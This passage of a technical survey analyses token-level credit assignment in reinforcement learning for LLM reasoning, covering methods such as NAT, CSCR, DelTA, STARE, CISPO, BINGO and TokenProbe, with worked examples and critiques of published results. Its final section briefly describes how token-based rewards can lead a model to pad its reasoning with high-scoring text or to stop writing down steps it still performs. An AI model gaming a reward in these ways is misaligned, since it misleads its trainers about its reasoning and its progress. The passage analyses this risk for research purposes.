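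If both advantages were −1, the same weights would push the common token up by 0.09. GRPO measures rewards against the group average, so these effects cancel at positions where the chance of success equals that average, but not when a response is going unusually well or badly. If the group average is 0.5 and the prefix has a 0.8 chance of success, the average advantage is 0.3 before dividing by the standard deviation, and the push on the common token is −0.027. The effects don't cancel this way under a rule that rewards rare tokens more in right answers and penalises them less in wrong ones, because both parts of the rule raise the rare token's probability.

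Entropy and the top-two margin avoid this bias because they depend only on the prefix. Surprisal and the Relative Surprisal Index depend on the token written, and attention, masking and hindsight scores can as well. MCPO's different rules for right and wrong answers do not introduce the bias, because with a right-or-wrong reward they multiply each position's ordinary update by one positive number. MCPO's normalisation does introduce a little, because the average weight of a response depends on later tokens.

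### Random masks that leave the average update unchanged

A mask can save computation without favouring any token if it is random and the software corrects for the tokens it leaves out. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, call this approach NAT. They keep token $t$ with probability $p_{i,t}$ and divide its contribution by that probability:

$$\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t \frac{m_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}}\,C_{i,t}$$

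Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if the software keeps the token and 0 otherwise, and $C_{i,t}$ is the token's term in the GRPO objective. A token kept a quarter of the time has a weight of 4 when kept, so its average weight is 1. The expected update is therefore the same as if every token were kept, provided every token has some chance of being kept.

The correction works even if the software selects uncertain tokens more often than certain ones, because it divides the uncertain tokens' contributions by a larger probability. This division also removes any extra emphasis on those tokens. NAT therefore trains on fewer tokens without changing which tokens get the credit.

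Masking tokens at random adds variance to the update. Keeping a token with probability $p$ and dividing its contribution by $p$ multiplies the average squared size of that contribution by $1/p$, so keeping half the tokens doubles it. Masking each token independently also saves little memory, because the model must still process the omitted tokens to compute the probabilities of later ones.

Random prefix cutting saves more because the software processes only the text before a random cutoff. With a minimum of 100 tokens, a 1,000-token response has 901 possible cutoffs, and only one includes the last token. That token gets a weight of 901 when the software keeps it, which makes updates from the end of a response, where the answer is, especially noisy.

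The table gives averages over five runs with Qwen3-8B. The method in the last row always keeps the first half of a response, so tokens in the second half have no chance of being selected and no correction is possible.

| Tokens used | MATH (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Peak memory (GB) | Update time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8 | 25.7 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 312 |
| Random half | 76.8 | 24.5 | 20.7 | 47.8 | 312 |
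| Random prefix | 76.4 | 23.6 | 20.1 | 39.2 | 220 |
| First half only | 63.3 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 33.8 | 183 |

Random prefixes cut memory by 18% and update time by 29% with little loss of accuracy. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell further, from 25.9% with all tokens to 19.0% with a random half of the tokens and 17.0% with random prefixes. Sang and colleagues consider these results on par because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. However, the interval for random prefixes was ±7.9 points, compared with ±2.7 for all tokens, so the test could easily have missed a real loss.

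### Should influential tokens get more credit or less?

Most methods give more weight to tokens that their labels mark as influential. Li, Kang and colleagues increase the weight of tokens that strongly affect the model's answer and reduce the weight of those with little effect. When an answer is right, RLSD, the method in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, gives more credit to tokens that become more likely once the model is shown the correct answer. In one of the paper's image problems, the decisive counting and subtraction steps received more credit. The argument for weighting tokens this way is that a few decisions determine the outcome, and uniform credit gives filler the same weight as those decisions.

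In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) argue for the opposite. They measured how the probability of every token in 400 responses changed under two extra prompts, one calling the solution correct and brilliant, the other calling it wrong and incoherent. Among tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both prompts, 91–96% moved in the same direction. They should have moved in opposite directions if these changes showed which tokens lead to a right answer. The largest changes were often at words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical operators barely moved.

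They conclude that sensitive tokens are mostly replaceable wording. Their method, CSCR, takes the larger of a token's two changes in log-probability as its sensitivity $s$. The raw weight is 1 for $s$ below 0.05, and otherwise

$$w = 1 - 0.2\,\big(1 - e^{-10(s-0.05)}\big)$$

A sensitivity of 0.15 gives a weight of 0.87, and the weight never falls below 0.8. CSCR then normalises the weights to average 1 in each response. The table shows results averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. RLCSD tries to remove changes unrelated to correctness by contrasting right and wrong rollouts.

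| Method | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| RLSD | 48.7 | 69.3 |
| RLCSD | 49.5 | 71.5 |
| CSCR | 53.7 | 73.3 |

These gains are large for such a small change. About 16% of tokens moved noticeably, so even if they all had the minimum weight, normalisation would raise the other tokens' weights by only about 3%.

Raising the weights of sensitive tokens by up to 20% also beat GRPO, though by less than lowering them did, so lowering the weights may not be what helps. Larger increases improved accuracy little, and lowering the weights by up to 50% or 100% made training collapse. The size of the change seems to matter at least as much as its direction.

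Sensitivity also partly measures uncertainty. A token with probability 0.99 can gain at most 0.01 in log-probability, while one with probability 0.3 can gain 1.2. The log-probabilities of digits may barely change because the model was already sure of them, regardless of how important they are. CSCR therefore tends to reduce credit at the uncertain positions that the 80/20 rule selects.

The disagreement with Li, Kang and colleagues is less direct than it looks, because their scores measure how a token affects the answer, whereas CSCR's measure how a hint affects the token. A token can strongly affect the answer while barely responding to the hint. CSCR does conflict with RLSD, since both methods use changes in probability caused by a hint. As a compromise, Zhang, Huang and colleagues subtract a token's log-probability under a wrong answer from its log-probability under the right one. If the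 right answer raises the log-probability by 0.30 and a wrong answer raises it by 0.25, only the difference of 0.05 counts. This removes the shared reaction that He, Wu and Wang found, and it gave the best average results on three models that reason about images.

### Tokens that right and wrong answers share

*DelTA* gives a different reason for reweighting. Right and wrong responses share many common tokens, such as formatting and names from the problem. Zhang, Wu and Lin argue that these shared tokens dominate the update and obscure the rarer ones that distinguish success from failure.

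They represent each token by its gradient, a vector $v$, and average the vectors separately over responses with positive and negative advantages. If $\mu_{\text{own}}$ is the average for the token's own side and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ the average for the opposite side, the weight before normalisation is

$$w = 0.8 + 0.4\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|v-\mu_{\text{other}}\|^2 - \|v-\mu_{\text{own}}\|^2}{\gamma}\right)$$

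The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes. A token equally close to both averages has a weight of 1. *DelTA* recomputes the averages using these scores, then scores the tokens again. It calculates the vectors from only the model's final layer to save computation.

Over seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 28.4% with Zhang, Wu and Lin's method, 23.0% with DAPO and 24.8% with the top-20% entropy rule. Qwen3-14B averaged 39.9%, 35.1% and 36.8% respectively. The improvement over DAPO depended on comparing the two sides. When they changed the method to favour tokens close to the average of their own side and ignore the other side, accuracy on the four-benchmark test fell to 17.9%, below DAPO's 19.1%.

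The explanation is less convincing than the results, because updates from tokens that right and wrong responses share largely cancel. The shared part cancels completely under GRPO's advantages when both kinds of response have the same average length. If the wrong ones are 50% longer and the algorithm averages over all tokens, half of the shared part remains, so the explanation applies mainly when lengths differ. The weights can also amplify chance patterns, since a word that happens to be more common in one batch's right responses will look typical of success.

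*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that rare tokens produce the largest gradients. The combined gradient from tokens with probability below 0.2 was about four times the size of the full gradient, while that from tokens above 0.8 was half the size of the full gradient. A subset's gradient can be larger than the full gradient because gradients from different tokens cancel. In the two-token example with equal weights, the rare token's updates lower the common token's score by 0.09 on average, and the common token's updates raise it by 0.09. If a mask drops either token, the other token's updates are no longer canceled.

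### Rare tokens and the loss of variety

During long training runs, a model's entropy often collapses. It writes nearly the same response every time, so the group offers little to compare. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, calculate how each token contributes. If training reinforces a token of probability $p$ with advantage $A$, the entropy at that position initially changes in proportion to

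$$-A\,\big[\,p(\log p + H) - S\,\big], \qquad S = \sum_v \pi_v^2(\log \pi_v + H)$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\pi_v$ the probability of token $v$. For the two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, $H$ is 0.325 and $S$ is 0.158. With an advantage of 1, reinforcing the common token changes entropy by −0.04, and reinforcing the rare one changes it by +0.36.

In this example, the common token appears nine times as often as the rare one but has one-ninth of the effect, so the two differences cancel exactly. Luo and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to models writing common tokens more often, but their own theorem proves that the cancellation holds for any set of probabilities. Entropy falls on average only when advantages are related to probabilities, for example because the model's more probable tokens are also more often right. Some loss of entropy is therefore a normal result of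 learning.

Among tokens with positive advantages, STARE raises the weight of those with the highest surprisal. One version also lowers the weight of the highest-surprisal tokens among those with negative advantages. STARE applies these weights only while average entropy is below a target. It outperformed DAPO and other methods by 4% to 8% in average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained stably with it for more than 5,000 steps.

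These weights depend on the token written, so STARE deliberately uses the bias derived above. With weights of 1 for the common token and 1.5 for the rare one, and equal advantages of 1, the push on the common token is −0.045. The rare token gains even though its advantage is no higher, which preserves variety but makes the credit somewhat less accurate. The entropy target limits how long this continues.

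Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that training needs both updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it. With only entropy-raising updates, the model stayed varied but earned less reward. With only entropy-lowering updates, reward rose early, but the model then lost variety and explored less. Their schedule weights the two kinds according to the trend in entropy instead of a fixed target. If entropy is falling quickly, it might give entropy-lowering updates a weight of 0.8 and entropy-raising ones the reciprocal, 1.25. The weights move back towards 1 as the fall slows.

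A rare token in a correct response can also be a mistake that the model recovered from. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, therefore do the reverse of STARE for some tokens. Their method, TACO, reduces positive credit, though never to zero, for tokens that are unusually rare given the model's predicted distribution at that position. TACO outperformed GRPO-style methods across four models and eight benchmarks.

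The two methods conflict only on some rare tokens. A token chosen from 20 equally likely options has a probability of 0.05 and a surprisal of 3.0 nats, which equals the average surprisal at its position. STARE may boost it, and TACO would probably reduce its credit little, if at all. A token with the same probability also has a surprisal of 3.0 nats when another token has a probability of 0.95, but the average there is 0.2. STARE treats the two rare tokens alike, while TACO would reduce the second one's credit. Neither method measures whether the token improved the chance of success.

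### Rare tokens lost to clipping

Even uniform credit weights tokens differently when a batch is reused for several updates. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) proves that GRPO's clipped update, without the drift penalty, is equivalent to weighting each token's log-probability by its advantage, a mask and the ratio $\rho_t$ of its current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. The ratio corrects for using old samples. If a token's probability has since risen from 0.01 to 0.02, the token appears in the batch half as often as it should, and a ratio of 2 makes up for that. *ReCo* (2026) warns that the growing ratio can also keep reinforcing tokens the model already favours, and proposes a weight of $p(1-p)$, which is small when the token's probability $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

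In correct answers, the mask mainly removes unlikely tokens, so the DAPO team raised the upper limit. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Aha", which the original model rarely wrote, were masked out after the first update on each batch. *DCPO* (2025) finds that the share of clipped tokens grows late in most training runs, and gives unlikely tokens a wider limit.

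MiniMax's solution, called CISPO, limits the ratio but keeps the token. Its contribution to the update is

$$\min(\rho_t,\, c)\; A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $c$ is the upper limit. For the token that rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the correct ratio is 2. With a limit of 1.28, GRPO's clipping would give it a weight of 0 in a right answer, and CISPO would give it 1.28. CISPO still gives the token too little weight, so it is slightly biased, but every token continues to contribute. MiniMax kept the method for its later models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

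Clipping cannot explain every loss of entropy. Luo and colleagues point out that if training uses each batch for only one update, the ratios stay near 1 and almost no tokens reach the clipping limit. Entropy can still collapse in that case, and changing the clipping rule does little to prevent it.

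## Penalising insignificant tokens to shorten reasoning

Training can also use token labels in the reward, which is lower when a response contains many tokens labelled dispensable. The aim is a model that reaches the same answers in less text, since every token takes time and computing power to generate.

### Why a uniform length penalty can cost accuracy

The simplest way to shorten reasoning is to charge a fixed price $\lambda$ for every token in a response of length $L$:

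$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda L$$

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.0005, a 200-token check lowers the reward by 0.10. Training then favours keeping the check only if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points, so a check that adds five points is removed along with one that adds none. A lower penalty would keep the useful check, but also more of the padding.

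Accuracy can fall further than the size of the length penalty alone would suggest. Checking adds penalised tokens to every rollout but helps only when there is a mistake to catch, so a small sample of rollouts gives a much clearer signal for brevity than for checking. On a problem the model almost never solves, the best policy under this reward is to give up quickly, and the model may then never find the long solution that works.

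GRPO can further increase the pressure on length. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct, three with 1,000 tokens and one with 1,200, and the length penalty is 0.0001 per token. The rewards are 0.90 for the three short rollouts and 0.88 for the long one. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the long rollout has an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong answer would get in a group with three right ones.

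### BINGO's reward

Liu and colleagues designed BINGO to charge mainly for filler. The external encoder LLMLingua-2 labels each token as significant or insignificant. BINGO counts the two kinds and compares each count with the count in a reference model's response. Let $x$ be the number of insignificant tokens divided by the reference number. The score for brevity is

$$c(x) = \cos\big(\min(x, \pi/2)\big)$$

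The reward for a correct response is $\lambda_c\,(1 + c)$. The reward for a wrong one is $\lambda_w\,(c - 1)$ plus a second term for its significant tokens. The table uses the best settings that Liu and colleagues found, in which both multipliers are 5.

| Insignificant tokens, relative to the reference | Cosine | Reward if correct | Filler penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 9.4 | −0.6 |
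| 1 | 0.54 | 7.7 | −2.3 |
| 1.57 or more | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The curve is flat near zero, so removing the last filler tokens barely raises the reward. It is steepest just below 1.57 and flat beyond that, so a response with three times the reference amount of filler gains nothing by cutting down to twice that amount. Significant tokens never lower a correct response's reward, however many it contains.

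For wrong responses, the charge on significant tokens depends on whether the model is still improving. BINGO fits a straight line to the accuracy of recent training batches and takes its slope, $k$. Let $s$ be the number of significant tokens relative to the reference. The second term is $\min(0,\ r_s - 5)$, where

$$r_s = \begin{cases} k\,s & \text{if } k \ge \beta \\ -\alpha\, t\, s & \text{if } k < \beta \end{cases}$$

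The counter $t$ starts when the slope first falls below the threshold $\beta$, and it grows as training continues. With a slope of 3 and a threshold of 2.5, a wrong response at the reference length scores −2 and one with 50% more significant tokens scores −0.5, so longer attempts at unsolved problems are penalised less. Once the counter has started, longer attempts are penalised more. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 4$, a wrong response at the reference length scores −7, and one that is half as long scores −6.

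The threshold of 2.5 is hard to interpret. If the slope measures accuracy as a fraction, it cannot exceed about 0.15 over ten steps. If it measures percentage points, accuracy has to rise by 2.5 points per step to reach the threshold. The software presumably rescales the slope, because otherwise the phase that encourages longer attempts would rarely occur.

BINGO's labels affect only the total reward for a response, so a filler token such as "So" gets no penalty of its own. PPO receives a single reward at the end, and its critic divides the credit among tokens without using the labels. The advantage over penalising labelled tokens directly is that a "Wait" that leads to 200 tokens of filler can, on average, be penalised for all of them. But this approach does not make credit assignment any easier.

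### BINGO's results

Liu and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 competition problems, allowing responses of up to 8,192 tokens for the two that write long reasoning traces. They also implemented the length rewards from five other methods in the same PPO software, which makes the comparison fairer than one between published scores. The table gives accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with average token counts in brackets. TheoremQA consists of questions that require applying a theorem.

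| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | TheoremQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81.4% (2,771) | 85.4% (1,310) | 32.3% (4,146) | 26.7% (6,961) |
| Length penalty on all responses (O1-Pruner) | 74.4% (991) | 81.4% (211) | 28.6% (524) | 26.7% (5,958) |
| Length penalty on correct responses (Kimi k1.5) | 80.4% (1,692) | 85.4% (739) | 34.4% (2,136) | 33.3% (5,159) |
| BINGO | 82.2% (894) | 87.0% (563) | 36.8% (1,648) | 33.3% (2,943) |

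BINGO cut response length on MATH-500 by 68% without losing accuracy, while O1-Pruner's uniform penalty produced responses of similar length but lost seven points of accuracy. The loss was smaller when Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 32,768 tokens and sampled three answers per problem. O1-Pruner then trailed accuracy-only training by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and beat it on TheoremQA.

The second test also shows how much a length limit can distort such comparisons. The untrained model scored 63.2% on MATH-500 with the short limit and 81.6% with the long one, although part of the difference may come from sampling tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. Accuracy-only training reached 82.3% in the second test, so most of its apparent gain over the untrained model disappeared. BINGO still beat accuracy-only training on all four benchmarks, by 1.9 to 10.0 points, so its lead does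 not come only from finishing before a short limit.

BINGO's savings vary widely. On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it cut GSM8K responses from 918 to 371 tokens but MATH-500 responses only from 1,536 to 1,400. With GRPO instead of PPO, it shortened the smaller model's MATH-500 responses by 31%.

More than two-thirds of the tokens BINGO removed on MATH-500 appear to have been ones the encoder had labelled significant. Liu and colleagues report that the share of significant tokens rose from 71% to 75%. If those shares apply to the average lengths in the table, the number of significant tokens fell from about 1,967 to 670, and the number of insignificant ones from about 804 to 224.

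One of their examples suggests why. The model has to work out what a man spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. The model trained only for accuracy finds the answer and then counts up to it again, from 12 sets for $60 and 13 sets for $65 to the total of $75. The encoder tends to score numbers highly, and these numbers are redundant only because the model has already solved the problem. But a penalty on the words around them can remove both, because a model that stops making such checks drops the numbers too.

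### Does separating the tokens help?

The ablation, which removes parts of the reward to see what each contributes, gives mixed evidence for the labels. Liu and colleagues judge it by length-adjusted accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average length and $L_{\max}$ is the limit of 8,192 tokens.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | TheoremQA | AIME 2024 |
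|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BINGO | 77.6 | 83.9 | 32.9 | 26.7 |
| Filler penalty only | 72.3 | 82.6 | 29.1 | 24.4 |
| The same penalty without separating the tokens | 71.2 | 83.3 | 31.3 | 14.7 |
| Trend-based reward only | 67.5 | 79.2 | 27.9 | 18.6 |
| Accuracy only | 66.2 | 78.2 | 22.7 | 10.3 |

Treating all tokens alike, instead of separating significant from insignificant ones, lowered the score on MATH-500 and AIME but raised it on GSM8K and TheoremQA. The only large difference was on AIME, where the version with labels solved 12 of the 30 problems and the version without them solved 8. Chance could easily produce that gap. On the other three benchmarks, treating all tokens alike scored 0.6 points higher on average.

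This reading depends on the third row being a variant of the second, as its place in the published ablation suggests. If Liu and colleagues instead removed the separation from full BINGO, the labels helped on all four tests, by 0.6 to 12 points. Either way, the ablation doesn't directly test whether the encoder's choices matter, because no run used random labels in the same proportions.

The adjusted score can also favour a method that solves fewer problems. On AIME, full BINGO scores 26.7 against 24.4 for the filler penalty alone, even though it solved 10 problems and the penalty alone solved 12. Full BINGO's answers were much shorter, which counts for more in the formula than two extra solutions.

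### What BINGO's proof establishes

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that penalising only insignificant tokens does less harm than penalising length. They assume that each insignificant token carries at most $\varepsilon$ information about the answer. The earlier example of the two operands shows that this assumption is too weak to support the proof.

If we set that problem aside, removing the insignificant tokens from a response of $T$ tokens loses at most $T\varepsilon$ of information. The proof then concludes that the error rate rises by at most $\varepsilon$, dropping the factor of $T$ without justification. With 1,000 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ nats, the information lost could be as much as 1 nat, more than the 0.69 nats needed to decide between two equally likely answers. The proof cites Fano's inequality for this step, but that inequality gives a minimum error rate for a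 given amount of missing information, and the step requires a maximum.

The main theorem compares two rewards:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda\,(\text{all tokens}), \qquad R_{\text{sig}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda\,(\text{insignificant tokens})$$

The theorem states that the expected reward is higher when only insignificant tokens are penalised than when all tokens are. For any given response this is true by definition, because the second reward penalises fewer tokens. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, a correct response with 600 significant and 400 insignificant tokens receives 0.5 under the first reward and 0.8 under the second, though its accuracy is the same. The theorem does not compare the models that result from training on each reward, so it does not show that the second leads to a smaller loss of accuracy.

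The argument for changing the penalty during training has a similar gap. Liu and colleagues assume that accuracy rises with length and then levels off, so any fixed penalty makes the model stop short of the best length. But in their equations, the final length depends only on the final penalty, so a schedule would settle at the same length as a fixed penalty equal to its final value. Any benefit has to come from what the model learns earlier in training, which the equations don't cover. The ablation is better support for the schedule, since adding the trend-based reward to the filler penalty raised the adjusted score on all four benchmarks.

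### TokenProbe: confidence as a sign of useful text

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, label tokens without an external encoder. They take the log-probability $\ell_t$ that the model gave to each token it wrote and compare it with the rest of the same response:

$$z_t = \frac{\ell_t - \bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities in the response, and $z_t$ is the normalised log-probability. TokenProbe is the name of both the method and the share of tokens for which $z_t$ is positive.

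Suppose the invented trace had only four tokens, "Let", "68", "So" and "Wait", with probabilities of 0.98, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. Their scores would be +0.94, +0.76, −0.11 and −1.59, so TokenProbe would be 0.5. In real traces, the model gives most tokens a probability near 1, and about three-quarters of tokens score above average.

Comparing each token with its own response makes it easier to compare models that differ in overall confidence. TokenProbe ranked four models correctly by accuracy, while average confidence did not, because a distilled DeepSeek model was less confident than a less accurate Qwen model. Within one model, Qwen3-4B, the quarter of responses with the highest TokenProbe values were correct 92.9% of the time and averaged 4,524 tokens, compared with 61.5% and 10,555 tokens for the lowest quarter. Some of that difference arises because easy problems produce short, confident,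 correct answers. A weaker association remained when Zeng and colleagues compared responses to the same problem and controlled for length.

Their main illustration for single tokens is a correct trace in which Qwen3-4B writes "Wait" 17 times. They examine four of these.

| Position in the trace | Normalised log-probability | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| Token 54 | +0.47 | Productive: finds a misinterpretation |
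| Token 103 | +0.22 | Productive: mild self-correction |
| Token 575 | −3.87 | Wasteful: confusion and hesitation |
| Token 1,273 | −4.13 | Wasteful: questions a confirmed result and leads to 700 more tokens |

The last reading is convincing, since the model had already worked out the answer twice. The first is unconvincing because the check found no misinterpretation. The problem defines an unusual operation on fractions, and the formula the model wrote before token 54 is the same as the one it copied out afterwards. Nobody resampled the trace from these positions, so the labels "productive" and "wasteful" are judgements based on reading the trace.

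The score also doesn't reflect whether a check is needed. In the invented trace, "Wait" helps after a wrong "58" and hurts after a correct "68", but the model writes it with probability 0.3 in both cases, so its score would be low each time.

### The two ways of training with TokenProbe

For training, Zeng and colleagues label short windows, usually ten tokens long, instead of single tokens. They add up the scores in every possible window, select the highest-scoring windows that do not overlap, and call the tokens inside them core and all others redundant. The length budget is the number of core tokens multiplied by a factor that shrinks during training.

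Selective KL anchoring changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Core tokens keep the usual penalty, as do all tokens in responses within the budget. When a response of $T$ tokens exceeds the budget $B$, its redundant tokens lose that penalty and get a term that lowers their probability, with strength proportional to

$$\frac{T - B}{T}$$

A response of 3,000 tokens with a budget of 2,000 has an excess of one third.

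Reward shaping changes the advantage only in correct responses. Before a common scaling factor is applied, each core token gains 0.05 times its normalised log-probability, and each redundant token in an over-budget response loses 0.08 times the excess. With an excess of one third, a core token with a normalised log-probability of +0.5 gains 0.025 and a redundant token loses 0.027. The bonus depends on the token written, so it introduces the bias described earlier for token-dependent weights. When two tokens are equally good, it further raises the probability of the more likely one.

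The table gives results for Qwen3 models on four mathematics benchmarks, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

| Model | Untrained | Selective KL anchoring | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.7% (5,890) | 42.3% (2,023) | 36.3% (1,806) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4% (6,132) | 61.0% (1,886) | 62.3% (2,026) |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% (6,252) | 62.7% (1,476) | 68.3% (2,313) |

On Qwen3-8B, selective anchoring removed 76% of tokens while maintaining accuracy, and reward shaping removed 63% and raised accuracy by 6.4 points. Reward shaping hurt the smallest model. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's lower success rate in training, since shaping applies only to correct responses.

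The 0.6-billion-parameter model appears to be the only one compared with ordinary GRPO on the same problems. Under GRPO, it reached 42.3% accuracy with 4,461 tokens. Selective anchoring matched that accuracy with fewer than half the tokens, so none of its small accuracy gain over the untrained model can be attributed to the labels. The same could be true of the 6.4-point gain on Qwen3-8B.

Pushing for shorter traces can also make a model collapse. Two of the smaller models trained stably until their reasoning had shrunk by a factor of about 1.6, then began repeating themselves up to the length limit and got no answers right. Zeng and colleagues treat 1.6 as a limit for these models on this kind of mathematics. The limit isn't general, because Qwen3-4B's training responses fell from about 3,700 tokens to between 1,600 and 1,800 without such a collapse.

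### Truncation and the lead over flagship models

Zeng and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B with selective anchoring beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.7% to 54.4%, at a similar length. The two averages are not comparable, because the Qwen figure is the simple mean of the four benchmark scores, while the Gemini figure counts every problem equally, which gives the easier benchmarks more weight. The table uses simple means throughout.

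| Model and limit | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to think for at most 2,048 tokens | 41.7 | 1,716 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8,192 tokens | 88.7 | 3,110 |
| Qwen3-8B, selective anchoring, 8,192 tokens | 62.7 | 1,476 |
| Qwen3-8B, reward shaping, 8,192 tokens | 68.3 | 2,313 |
| Qwen3-8B untrained, 8,192 tokens | 61.9 | 6,252 |
| Qwen3-8B untrained, longer limit | 72.5 | 9,244 |

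The Qwen models led Gemini only because Gemini had a shorter token budget. With the same limit, Gemini scored 20 points above the better Qwen model, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 10% to 80%. Other large models in the comparison were clearly cut off too. Kimi K2, for example, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solved none of the problems. Zeng and colleagues added the longer Gemini run themselves and now emphasise cost. They estimate that their 4-billion-parameter model is 120 times cheaper per output token.

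Truncation probably also explains the gain over the untrained Qwen3-8B. With a higher token limit, that model scored 72.5%, above both trained versions. On this evidence, reward shaping cut token use by three-quarters and accuracy by about four points, a tradeoff many users would accept.

Training worked better than cutting responses short. When Zeng and colleagues stopped the untrained Qwen3-4B at 2,048 tokens, 93% of its responses hit the limit and accuracy fell to 31.9%. The trained versions scored 61.0% and 62.3% with responses of about that length.

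### Are uncertain tokens redundant or decisive?

TokenProbe treats low-confidence text as waste, while the 80/20 study found that training on only the most uncertain tokens could match or beat training on all of them. Entropy identifies positions where the model still has a choice, and so where an update can change its behaviour, whereas TokenProbe is meant to identify text that the model could leave out. A hesitant passage can meet both criteria, since learning not to hesitate there would be a useful change.

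This does not remove the conflict, because hesitant passages also contain decisions. Zeng and colleagues sorted 200 windows from 20 responses by content. Of the highest-scoring windows, 98% contained mostly symbols, such as pieces of equations, and only 1% were decisive reasoning. Of the lowest-scoring windows, 57% were hedging or repetition, but 27% were decisive reasoning. The rule therefore treats nearly all of the decisive reasoning in this sample as redundant.

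Their deletion tests seem to support the rule. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens from finished MATH traces reduced correctness by 2.6%, compared with 1.1% for random tokens and 0.8% for the lowest-scoring ones. But deleting tokens from a finished trace understates how much plans matter, as explained earlier.

In a failed experiment, Zeng and colleagues cut low-scoring text from stronger models' traces, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on what remained. The filter removed more than 90% of self-correction phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually". Accuracy fell by 33 to 51 points, and the models often repeated one phrase until they reached the length limit. The relationship between confidence and correctness also reversed, so that wrong answers now had higher TokenProbe values than correct ones. Other faults in the shortened data may have contributed, but the scores alone were clearly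 not enough to determine what to delete.

The same labels are less harmful in reinforcement learning because they only adjust an update that still depends on whether the answer is correct. If a "Wait" regularly helps the model correct a mistake, the reward for the correct answer can outweigh a small penalty on the word. The penalty also applies only to responses over the budget. These safeguards work best when the model can already solve the problems and mainly needs to stop sooner. On problems it can't yet solve, making its unlikely choices even less likely could keep it from trying the alternatives it needs.

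### Charging for steps, tokens or the decision to think

A stepwise penalty replaces the label with a measure of progress. After each step, the software checks how probable the correct answer has become if the model has to answer at once, then penalises the steps that raised this probability too little. Suppose a solution has three steps:

| Step | Tokens | Probability of the correct answer | Gain |
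|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a method | 30 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0 |
| Carry it out | 80 | 0.20 → 0.90 | +0.70 |
| Check again | 60 | 0.90 → 0.91 | +0.01 |

Penalising gains below 0.05 removes the second check, as intended, but also discourages choosing the method. In the hexadecimal problem, it would likewise penalise the decision to convert the number. Sampling full continuations would credit that decision properly but would take much more compute.

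IAPO (information-aware policy optimization) bases each token's advantage on how much information the token adds about the final answer, given the text before it. A repeated result, such as the second "68" in the invented trace, therefore gets no credit. A choice of method is still hard to value this way, because it may add no information about the answer until the model has applied the method.

Root-token optimisation trains only the token that selects long or short reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, with 0.05 deducted per thousand tokens, and a short answer takes 200 tokens while a long one takes 3,000. On an easy problem where short answers succeed 95% of the time and long ones 97%, the expected rewards are 0.94 and 0.82. On a harder problem with success rates of 50% and 90%, they are 0.49 and 0.75, so the model should reason at length.

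Credit assignment is unusually simple here because the difference in average reward between long and short rollouts is the effect of that one token. But the token needs its own term in the update. GRPO averages by length, so without that term the token would have one-fifteenth as much weight in a 3,000-token response as in a 200-token one, and the model would learn about the two options at very different rates. The method also can't remove unnecessary tokens from a long response once the model has chosen to write one.

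## How token credit can distort the reasoning

Training with token labels can change what a model writes as well as how much. The model may pad its reasoning with text that scores well, drop useful tokens, or stop writing down steps that it still performs. The size of these risks depends largely on whether a label rescales the outcome reward or adds a reward for particular text.

### Rescaling a reward and paying for text

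Suppose a model writes "Wait" and checks its answer with probability 0.3, and otherwise stops. The choice doesn't affect its chance of success. If a method doubles the credit at that position, the rewards for right answers and the penalties for wrong ones both double, so they still cancel on average.

If the method instead adds 0.1 to the reward of every response that contains "Wait", the word's average advantage is 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07. The push on its raw score is 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021, and it stays positive until the model writes "Wait" every time.

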